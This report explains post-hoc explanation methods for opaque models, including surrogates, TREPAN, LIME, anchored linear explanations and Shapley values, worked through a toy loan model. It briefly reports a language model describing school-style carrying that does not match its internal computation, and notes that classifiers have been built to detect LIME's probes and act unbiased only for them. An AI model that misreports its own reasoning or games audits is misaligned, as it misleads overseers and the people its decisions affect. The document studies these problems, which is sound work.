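# Post-hoc explanations of opaque AI models: methods, the balance of accuracy and simplicity, and how soon to explain

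## What an opaque model is and what an explanation given afterwards can offer

An AI model takes in facts, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Many models do this in a way that is too complicated for a person to follow by reading the model. These models are called opaque, "black box" or "non-interpretable". A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output or behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. It might be a short list of the facts that counted most in one decision, or a few rules that approximate the whole model. Interpretable models don't need a post-hoc explanation because they are simple enough to read directly.

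Much of the demand for explanations comes from decisions that seriously affect people's lives. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as examples. But the explanation is separate from the model and can have errors of its own. It also leaves things out, because an explanation as complicated as the model would be no easier to follow. The main difficulty of the subject is judging how much an explanation can leave out before it misleads.

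### Readable trees, unreadable ensembles

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, 2025) fitted one to the 2022 General Social Survey to predict household income. Its questions are about the spouse's years of education and the social class respondents say they belong to. The tree has four end points, so four sentences can account for every prediction it can make. A reader can understand a tree this small as a whole, and Dasgupta and Frost (*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, 2022) observe that it then serves as an explanation of every prediction at once.

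Liu and colleagues also fitted an ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of many trees. They used boosting, a method in which each new tree is fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree six questions deep has up to 2⁶ = 64 end points, so 500 such trees can contain up to 32,000 rules. That is too many for anyone to read, and reading them would explain little, because each household falls under 500 rules, one from every tree, and the prediction is their sum. The ensemble is more accurate than the single tree, however. On households outside the training data, it accounts for 55% of the variation in income, compared with 28% for the single tree. In 2001, Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed another kind of tree ensemble, the random forest, gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

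Besides being long, an ensemble can require a great deal of computation to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to answer specific questions about a model, such as how few inputs would have to change to change its decision. For a single tree, the computing time for this question grows manageably with the tree's size. For an ensemble, the problem is NP-complete, so on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can solve every case in manageable time. Keeping the number of trees small helps, but making each tree smaller does not. A combination of only two linear models is already hard to explain in this sense, even though a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is usually the textbook example of a readable model. These are worst-case results, and a given ensemble may well be easier. Some questions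 are also hard for a single tree. Finding the smallest set of input values that settles a decision, whatever the other values are, is NP-complete even then.

A neural network is opaque for a similar reason. It consists of layers of units, and each unit adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes the result through a simple function. Anyone who has the model's file can check any single step. But training set the weights, so there is no programmer to ask what a particular weight is for, and there are too many steps to follow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language models perform billions of computations for every word they write. Opacity is therefore different from secrecy. A bank may keep a ten-line scorecard secret, but the scorecard is still interpretable to anyone allowed to see it.

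### What an explanation has to work with

Phillips and colleagues note that many post-hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. These methods submit chosen cases, record the outputs and build an explanation from the pattern. Others need the model's internals, meaning its weights and the intermediate values it computes. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces this distinction to surveys of the 1990s, which called the first kind "pedagogical" and the second "decompositional".

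The choice between querying a model and examining its internals often depends on who owns it. An organisation that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to see inside it but can still query it. Querying reveals only how the model behaves on the cases somebody thought to try, and two models that work quite differently can agree on all of those. Access to the internals can in principle show how the model produced an output, but when Anthropic's researchers traced pathways inside one of the company's language models in early 2025, a prompt of a few dozen words took them some hours, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

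Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one application, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many inputs. The two can give different impressions of the same model, because a fact that rarely matters across all applicants may be the reason a particular application was refused.

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Asking readers whether an explanation looks right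 does not test its faithfulness, because readers who need the explanation do not already understand the model and can judge only plausibility. The problem is worse when language models write the explanations, because their text is fluent whether or not it is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that persuasive but unfaithful text can hide a model's reliance on a chance correlation, and that researchers have to assess faithfulness indirectly, using tests that do not always agree.

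Simplicity, the remaining quality, is how little the reader must take in, measured in features, rules or words. Simpler explanations tend to be less faithful to the model. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who describes a new finding to a colleague in full technical detail and to a student in a much shorter form. They also cite the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which is better for leaving out why forecasters expect a tornado, because people have to act at once. The conflict is milder with an interpretable model, because the model itself provides an exact explanation. Lin cautions in *How can we provide post-hoc explanations for black-box AI models?* that explanations of opaque models are approximate and may vary from one run to the next. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations are good enough for serious decisions. *Interpretability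 Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes one school that trusts only models built to be explainable and another that thinks explaining a model afterwards is possible, though hard.

### A right answer with a wrong explanation, and the reverse

"Accuracy" causes confusion here because it can refer to the prediction or to the explanation. In Anthropic's study, a correct prediction came with an inaccurate explanation. Its model Claude adds 36 and 59 and gets 95. The researchers found two parallel pathways inside the model, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines the last digit. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is plausible but doesn't match the internal computation. Anthropic suggests this happens because the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do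 them without that guidance.

Developers are familiar with the opposite case, in which the prediction is wrong but the explanation is accurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a developer who studies a wrong prediction to find out whether the model relies on a spurious feature, one that happened to accompany the answer in the training data. Suppose a model reports pneumonia in a healthy patient because of a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. An explanation that points to the label is accurate. One that points to the lungs would look more sensible but would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

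Accurate predictions are not evidence that a model's explanations are faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models that reason in writing before they answer, gave models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer. Models that followed it were "faithfully wrong". Across models and tasks, after controlling for general differences between them, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

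Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even accurate predictions and an accurate explanation of the model do not show that the world works the way the model does. If a loan model raises an applicant's risk score for a missed payment, a faithful explanation will include that, but it gives no evidence that missing a payment causes people to default later. Losing a job may cause both.

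### Where the practice came from, and who asks

The AI systems of earlier decades mostly applied explicit logical rules and could print a trace of their steps, though Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that these traces fell short of what users needed. Neural networks offered no comparable trace. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a network to 1988 and count many more in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Midway through that first wave, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* set the task of turning a trained network into a description that people can understand and that classifies cases as the network does. Their program, TREPAN, queried the network and built a decision tree from its outputs. The next large push came from DARPA, the US military's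 research agency, which drew up a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The systems were intended for people who have to act on a system's advice, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue.

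Recipients of an explanation may want different things from it. Developers look for faults, managers have to justify outputs to customers, and auditors want formal documentation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that such documentation can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require explainability methods, but appliedAI Institute's compliance guide, *Explainability*, lists provisions that they can help meet, including human oversight and a person's right to an explanation of an individual decision.

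The duty is more definite for refused borrowers in the United States. Under a rule dating from 1976, a lender that turns down an application must state its principal reasons. Official guidance requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", although the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes: to discourage discrimination, on the theory that having to give reasons deters it, and to let applicants correct errors or improve their position. A notice that misstates the reasons defeats both purposes. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew circulars that had explained how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

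### A loan model small enough to check

A small loan model will serve to try out each method of explanation. It scores risk from three yes/no facts about an applicant: high debt (H), a missed payment (M) and a short job history (S). Each letter stands for 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is not, and

Score = 10 + 20H + 30M + 20HM + 10S.

The lender declines any application that scores 60 or more. Three facts allow eight cases.

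| High debt (H) | Missed payment (M) | Short job history (S) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Accept |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | Decline |

The term 20HM adds 20 points only when high debt and a missed payment occur together. A missed payment therefore adds 30 points for someone without high debt and 50 for someone with it, so no single number describes its effect on the score.

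A model that fits in a table of eight rows is not opaque. With thirty yes/no facts, the table would have more than a billion rows, and nobody could read off the pattern. This section shows the formula only so that the reader can check each explanation against it. A procedure that works by queries could only submit cases and see the scores, without access to the formula.

In this report's running example, all three facts apply to the applicant, who scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 90, so the lender declines. A refusal letter giving "short job history" as the reason would be brief, and most people would find it believable. But with a long job history, the same applicant would score 80, and the lender would still decline.

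## Fitting a simple model to imitate the opaque one

People can study an opaque model by training a simple model, called a surrogate, to give the same outputs and then examining the surrogate instead. A global surrogate imitates the opaque model across all its inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only around one input, such as a single loan application. Training either kind requires only the ability to query the opaque model.

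To build a global surrogate, the builder runs the opaque model on a set of inputs, often the training data, and fits a small decision tree or a short list of rules to the outputs. Because the surrogate is fitted to the model's outputs rather than the true answers, it imitates the model's mistakes too. The builder then measures fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the model, on inputs not used in the fitting. If the model outputs a category, fidelity is the share of these inputs on which the two agree. If it outputs a number, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In *Annexe 3*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends R² for this purpose and warns that surrogates often miss interactions among features.

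### TREPAN and its invented cases

TREPAN, the program that Craven and Shavlik wrote in the 1990s to turn neural networks into decision trees, extends this method by generating extra cases. An ordinary tree-building program chooses the lowest questions using very few cases, because every question splits the remaining data. To create a new case, TREPAN draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping to the answers already given on the branch, and has the network classify the result. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question, although one of the datasets, on heart disease, had only 303 patients.

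To choose which branch to extend next, TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. A question can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of high debt, missed payment and short job history". The user limits the tree's size, because some networks would need a very large tree to match closely.

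With a limit of 15 questions, TREPAN's trees for four datasets averaged between 9 and 12 questions. Their agreement with their networks on held-out cases ranged from 85.7% (DNA promoters) to 95.9% (votes in the US Congress). They were also more accurate than trees that conventional programs had learned directly from the data. For finding protein-coding regions in DNA, a conventional tree had 155 questions and was right 90.3% of the time, while TREPAN's had 10 questions and was right 91.4% of the time. The network was right 94.1% of the time. The question count makes TREPAN's tree look a little simpler than it was, because its 10 questions contained 36 conditions.

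The fidelity figures are high, but they are averages. On the heart-disease data, the tree and the network agree on 94.1% of patients. They classify about one patient in 17 differently, and nothing in the tree identifies those patients.

### What a linear fit hides in the loan model

In the loan model, a tree with two questions reproduces all eight decisions: decline if the applicant has high debt and has missed a payment, and otherwise accept. The tree can leave out job history because it never changes the outcome. The score is harder to imitate. Suppose the surrogate has to be linear, so that each fact adds a fixed number of points. The least-squares method chooses the points that make the sum of the squared differences from the model as small as possible. Over the eight cases, counted equally, it gives

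Surrogate score = 5 + 30H + 40M + 10S.

A linear formula cannot include 20HM, the interaction between high debt and a missed payment, so the fit replaces it with its best linear approximation, 10H + 10M − 5. The surrogate gives the applicant 5 + 30 + 40 + 10 = 85, while the model gives 90. The surrogate is 5 points off in every case. It is too low when high debt and a missed payment are both present or both absent, and too high when only one is present.

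This surrogate is excellent by the usual measures. Its R² is 0.96, and with the same cut-off of 60 it makes the same decision as the model in all eight cases. But it misrepresents how the model works. It adds 40 points for a missed payment whether or not the applicant has high debt, while the model adds 30 points without high debt and 50 with it. This error could matter to an applicant. Someone who knows that their score is 90 and sees that high debt added 30 points will conclude that clearing the debt would leave 60, which is still a refusal. The model would actually give 50, and the lender would accept.

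### LIME: a fit around one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) fitted a surrogate around one input at a time instead of imitating the whole model. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes altered copies of the input by removing random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the opaque model on every copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and presents the weights of those features as the explanation.

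Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the opaque model. The first term is the error, the sum over all altered copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The factor π(z) is the closeness weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only copies very similar to the original count. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model.

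The penalty sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. Without it, LIME would use every feature that reduced the error at all. A heavy penalty shortens the explanation but increases the error. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that, so K, which the user chooses, is the length of the explanation. Limiting the equally weighted loan fit to two facts would drop job history and move the applicant's surrogate score from 85 to 80.

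The closeness weights also affect the fit. If we divide a case's weight by four for each fact that differs from the applicant's, the least-squares fit to the loan model becomes −2.8 + 36H + 46M + 10S.

| | Model | Equal weights | Weighted by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 90 | 85 | 89.2 |
| Fall if high debt is removed | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| Fall if the missed payment is removed | 50 | 40 | 46 |
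| Fall if short job history is removed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Score of a person with none of the three facts | 10 | 5 | −2.8 |

The local fit is much better for this applicant and worse for people unlike the applicant. It still has no interaction term, so a reader would not learn from it that the two main facts reinforce each other.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models they could read, built to use no more than ten features for any one input. LIME's explanations, also ten features long, recovered more than 90% of the features the models used. This is encouraging, though sparse models like these are the easiest for a sparse surrogate to imitate. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned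 snow as a possible cue. After the students also saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The paper acknowledges two limits of this kind of surrogate. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone is everywhere in the image. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies and showing users the result.

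### Width, unrealistic inputs and unstable answers

In the loan table, the missed payment counts for 40 in the wider neighbourhood and 46 in the narrower one, and a still narrower neighbourhood would bring the figure closer to 50. Each figure is correct for its neighbourhood, but the method does not determine which neighbourhood to use. According to the ICO, small changes in the neighbourhood's scale can produce very different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a sharply curved model calls for a narrow neighbourhood, but that a user who cannot see inside the model does not know how sharply it curves.

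A very narrow neighbourhood also causes problems, as *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) showed for images. LIME switches each patch on or off at random, so a typical copy of an image with 20 patches is missing ten. At the default width for images, that copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy missing one patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and copies missing at most one patch turn up about twice in 100,000 draws. With so little weight on the copies, a small stabilising term in the calculation, normally harmless, dominates and pulls all the simple model's coefficients towards zero. What remains of them depends on which copies happened to be drawn. In one example, two runs with 16,384 copies each produced explanations with an overlap below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

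*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that the explanation settles on a fixed answer as the number of copies grows. But the number of copies that guarantees this rises with the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by at least 128. It rises even more steeply as the neighbourhood narrows.

The altered copies may also be nothing like real inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME's usual sampling ignores the dependencies between features. A lender's data might record both a missed payment and whether the person has ever borrowed. Altering the two separately produces records of people who missed a payment on a loan they never had. The model was not trained on such people, yet its scores for them affect the explanation. TREPAN has the same weakness, since it draws each feature separately. Researchers have even used the difference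 between real and altered inputs to deceive LIME, by building biased classifiers that detect its altered copies and give unbiased predictions for them.

Instability is the fault users are most likely to notice. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours and ran LIME 100 times on the same case, each time with 1,000 altered copies and a limit of five features. Only three features appeared in every explanation. Instability depends on the case as well as the method. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to energy systems. Ten repeated runs agreed closely for fault detection but varied more when a neural network predicted the energy use of buildings near the boundary between two building types.

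### Repairs

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME adds a statistical test of whether LIME has enough copies. LIME picks its features one at a time, and when two are nearly tied, their order may depend on chance. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably stay ahead in a fresh sample. If not, it calculates how many more copies it needs, generates them and starts again, up to a set maximum. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Over 20 runs on one tumour, the index for the top feature rose from 0.61 with LIME to 1 with S-LIME, and for the top five from 0.59 to 0.85.

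The gain was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, where LIME had 600 features to choose from. With up to 100,000 copies instead of LIME's 1,000, agreement on the top five features rose from 0.26 to 1 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. If two features matter equally, though, no number of copies will rank them reliably. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear model with a few features may not suit this kind of network, in which case S-LIME would consistently give a poor explanation.

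The Jaccard index ignores order, so two explanations that rank the same features in opposite orders count as identical. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead ranks the image regions by importance in each run and averages the correlation between rankings over all pairs of runs.

Tan and colleagues' GLIME changes how the copies are sampled. LIME samples widely and then gives nearly all the copies little weight. One version of GLIME builds the closeness weights into the sampling, so that near copies are common and all copies count equally. In the loan model, dividing a case's weight by four for each changed fact is equivalent to keeping each fact with a probability of 80%. Both methods converge to the same explanation, but this version of GLIME does so exponentially faster. Other versions sample small variations around the input. This also improves the local fit, because greyed-out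 images are far from the original however they are weighted.

Other repairs have drawbacks too. One variant tunes the width automatically to balance stability against fidelity, but *Green LIME* notes that this requires running LIME many times for a single explanation. Another replaces the invented copies with real records from the training data, which removes the randomness but requires access to the data and enough records close to the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a kind of tree, on the reasoning that a surrogate must be simple but have enough capacity to follow the model. In the loan model, a tree would show the interaction, since it can check for a missed payment only after establishing that debt is high.

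Choosing among these repairs is difficult because few studies compare them with each other. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued nearly 50 variants and found no public code for half of them. Many of the papers tested their variant only against the original 2016 LIME.

### Probabilistic Linear Explanations

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) questions the error that LIME minimises. Its explanations are also linear, but must meet two strict conditions. They may use at most k terms, including the constant, because people can handle only a few interacting facts at once. They must also match the model's output exactly for the input being explained, a condition called anchoring. The equally weighted loan fit fails this condition because it gives 85 for an applicant the model scored 90.

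Anchoring the linear fit to the applicant's score makes it less accurate overall. The best linear fit that gives the applicant exactly 90 is 2.5 + 32.5H + 42.5M + 12.5S, and its average squared error over the eight cases is 31.25, compared with 25 for the unanchored fit. It also overstates the effect of job history, which is always worth 10 points in the opaque model.

The paper measures the result in two ways. Fidelity error is the surrogate's average error over the whole neighbourhood. Relevance error covers only the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the actual one. It is the average difference between the model's outputs for those inputs and its output for the actual one. Suppose an explanation of the loan refusal mentions only high debt and short job history. Two of the eight cases share both facts, and the lender accepts one of the two, so the relevance error is one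 half. An explanation that mentions high debt and the missed payment has a relevance error of zero, because the lender declines every applicant with both.

Relevance error is the more useful measure for someone reading an explanation of their own case, but minimising it exactly for a neural network is computationally infeasible. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise fidelity error and prove that, for an anchored explanation, relevance error is at most (1 + q)ᵏ times fidelity error, where q is the odds that a fact changes in an altered copy. Their exact solver found a provably optimal explanation for every dataset with up to 69 features, and their fast approximation took less than 0.15 seconds even with 1,652.

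They tested both against LIME on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval, heart disease, house prices and bicycle hire. Half the datasets had categories to predict and half had numbers. Once converted to yes/no features, each dataset had between 12 and 1,652 features. The researchers explained ten outputs from each network, using at most five terms and 5,000 altered copies. Each feature in a copy had about a 27% chance of being changed.

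The average fidelity error was nearly the same on fresh copies as on the copies used for fitting. The two differed by at most 0.005 on every dataset for the exact solver, the fast approximation and LIME. However, the fresh copies came from the same artificial neighbourhood, so this does not show how well the explanations hold for real people similar to the applicant.

The two measures ranked the methods differently, as four of the datasets illustrate. Lower is better in every column.

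| Dataset | Fidelity error, exact solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, because its surrogate is not anchored, meaning it does not have to match the model's output for the input being explained. LIME kept to five terms in all 160 explanations but never reproduced that output. In 7 of the 80 explanations of a category, its surrogate missed the model's answer by more than half the distance between the two categories. A surrogate that does not have to match the model on the input itself can fit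 the neighbours better, and LIME's advantage in fidelity was strongly correlated with the size of this miss (0.92). On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of copies, LIME had higher relevance error even with 100,000 copies than the anchored methods had with 100.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new methods, because LIME ran with its default settings and its design does not require anchoring. Results also varied widely among the ten outputs from each network. But the difference was nearly always in the same direction, so an explanation can have a good fidelity score and still be wrong about the case it is meant to explain.

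Anchoring does not fix the older problems. The altered copies still change each feature independently, and because the researchers split a quantity such as income into four yes/no bands, a copy may fall into two bands or none. The limit of five also applies to bands, although a reader would count income as one fact. A linear explanation still cannot show that two facts reinforce each other. Koriche and colleagues propose allowing products of features as terms. Adding HM as a term would make a linear fit to the loan model exact.

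## Scoring each input's share: Shapley values and gradients

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in an output. The coefficients of a linear surrogate are a kind of attribution, but they depend on the neighbourhood and need not add up to any particular total. For the loan applicant, they sum to 80 in the equally weighted fit and 92 in the fit weighted by closeness. Shapley values, which come from game theory, must add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input, the baseline.

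### Averaging over every order of arrival

The applicant scores 90, and a baseline person with none of the three facts scores 10, which leaves 80 points to share out. One way is to start from the baseline, switch the facts on one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. But the credit depends on the order. If high debt comes first, it adds 20 points and the missed payment then adds 50. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 30 and high debt then adds 40. There is no reason to prefer one order, so the Shapley value averages each fact's credit over all possible orders.

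| Order of arrival | High debt adds | Missed payment adds | Short job history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, M, S | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| H, S, M | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| S, H, M | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| M, H, S | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| M, S, H | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| S, M, H | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The averages sum to 80, which is 90 minus 10.

A feature's contribution depends on which features are already present but not on the sequence in which they came. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula for the Shapley value of feature i:

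φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

The sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out i. There are n features in all and |T| in T. The term v(T) is the model's output when only the features in T have their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. When i is the missed payment, T can be empty, high debt alone, short job history alone, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the added points are 30, 50, 30 and 50, and the weighted total is again 40.

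Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part, and proved that it is the only division with four properties. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states them for models:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features that always contribute equally get equal shares.
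- Uninformativeness: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

These properties determine the loan scores without any averaging. By additivity, we can divide each term of the formula separately. The term 20H gives 20 points to high debt, 30M gives 30 to the missed payment, and 10S gives 10 to job history. The 20 points from 20HM require both high debt and a missed payment, so by symmetry each gets 10. This brings high debt to 30 points and the missed payment to 40.

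The equally weighted surrogate had the same three coefficients because it also splits a two-way interaction in half. The two methods give different results when three facts interact. If 12 points depended on all three facts being present, Shapley values would give each fact 4 points, while the equally weighted linear fit would give each 3 and leave part of the 12 unexplained.

A Shapley value is easy to misread as the effect of removing a fact. The missed payment's share is 40, but removing it would lower the applicant's score by 50, from 90 to 40, because this also removes the 20 interaction points, half of which count toward high debt's share. The effects of removing each fact on its own are 40, 50 and 10. They sum to 100, more than the 80 points available, because they count the interaction twice. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs the effect of a change rather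 than a share of the score.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

The formula requires the model's output when only some of the features are present, but most models cannot run with a feature left out, so each missing feature needs a substitute value. In the calculation above, that value was the baseline's "no". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline takes little compute, since each set of features needs only one run of the model, but that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) stresses. If the applicant is compared with someone who has high debt but neither of the other facts, high debt gets no share, because the two people do not differ in it.

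Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, in 2017. Most SHAP software fills in the missing features with values from a set of background cases and averages the outputs. Researchers call this the marginal or interventional version. The conditional or observational version averages only over cases that share the known feature values. The two versions differ when features are related.

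Suppose the lender also records whether a person rents (R). The loan formula ignores renting, but in the lender's data everyone with high debt rents and nobody else does. Suppose also that high debt, missed payments and short job histories are independent of one another and each apply to half of all applicants, so the average score is 45. The applicant, who rents, then gets these shares.

| What replaces a missing fact | H | M | S | R | Total shared |
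|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| The facts of a person with high debt only | 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Background values, drawn without regard to the known facts | 17.5 | 22.5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Values from people who share the known facts | 8.3 | 23.3 | 5 | 8.3 | 45 |

In the last row, half of high debt's share goes to renting, which the model never uses, because learning that a person rents reveals that they have high debt. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same point with a model that returns its first input. The second input's marginal score is zero, but its conditional score is non-zero if the two inputs are correlated.

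*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises a dispute among researchers over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one runs the model on combinations of values that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. In the example above, the marginal version would run the loan model on people with high debt who do not rent, and the lender has none.

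For an auditor looking for discrimination, the marginal version better shows whether the formula uses a protected characteristic such as race. The conditional version can give that characteristic a share because the formula uses something closely related to it. Both facts may interest the auditor, but readers can't tell which one a score establishes unless the report names the version. In practice, analysts often choose a version for convenience, because sampling from the right conditional distribution is difficult.

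Even once the version is chosen, the scores depend on details that readers seldom see. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs with different background samples can give different explanations of the same output from the same model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping a feature's values into custom bands can also change its rank. A lender could choose age bands to make age, a protected feature, look less important.

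For a linear model with independent background values, a feature's share simplifies to its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its average. Short job history enters the loan formula as a linear term, so its share in the third row is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Three facts form eight subsets, few enough to work through by hand. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so thirty features give more than a billion, and each subset may need one run of the model for every background case. Exact calculation is therefore infeasible for most models. The simplest approximation adds the features in randomly drawn orders and averages each feature's contribution over those orders.

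KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It draws sets of features, runs the model with the remaining features replaced by background values, and fits a linear model to the outputs. LIME leaves the user to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. KernelSHAP fixes the weight of a set T at

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|) ],

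where C(n, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the least-squares coefficients over all the sets are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit has to match the model at both the baseline and the actual input. KernelSHAP's surrogate is therefore anchored, which LIME's is not.

In the loan model, the six other sets each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 30, 40 and 10. With thirty features, a set containing one feature has a weight of 1/30, and a set containing fifteen has a weight of about one in 1.2 billion. When queries are limited, it helps most to query the smallest and largest sets, because they are few and heavily weighted. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) knew of no proven bound on how far KernelSHAP's results can be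 from the true values.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles. Because Shapley values are additive, it can explain each tree separately and sum the results. Within a tree, only the features tested along a path can affect whether a case reaches the end of that path. TreeSHAP follows each path once and counts how many sets of features of each size would lead there, instead of trying each set separately. The number of steps for a tree grows roughly with its number of end points times the square of its depth. The ensemble described earlier, with 500 trees of up to 64 end points and a depth of six, takes about 500 × 64 × 36, or 1.2 million, steps, however many features the data contain.

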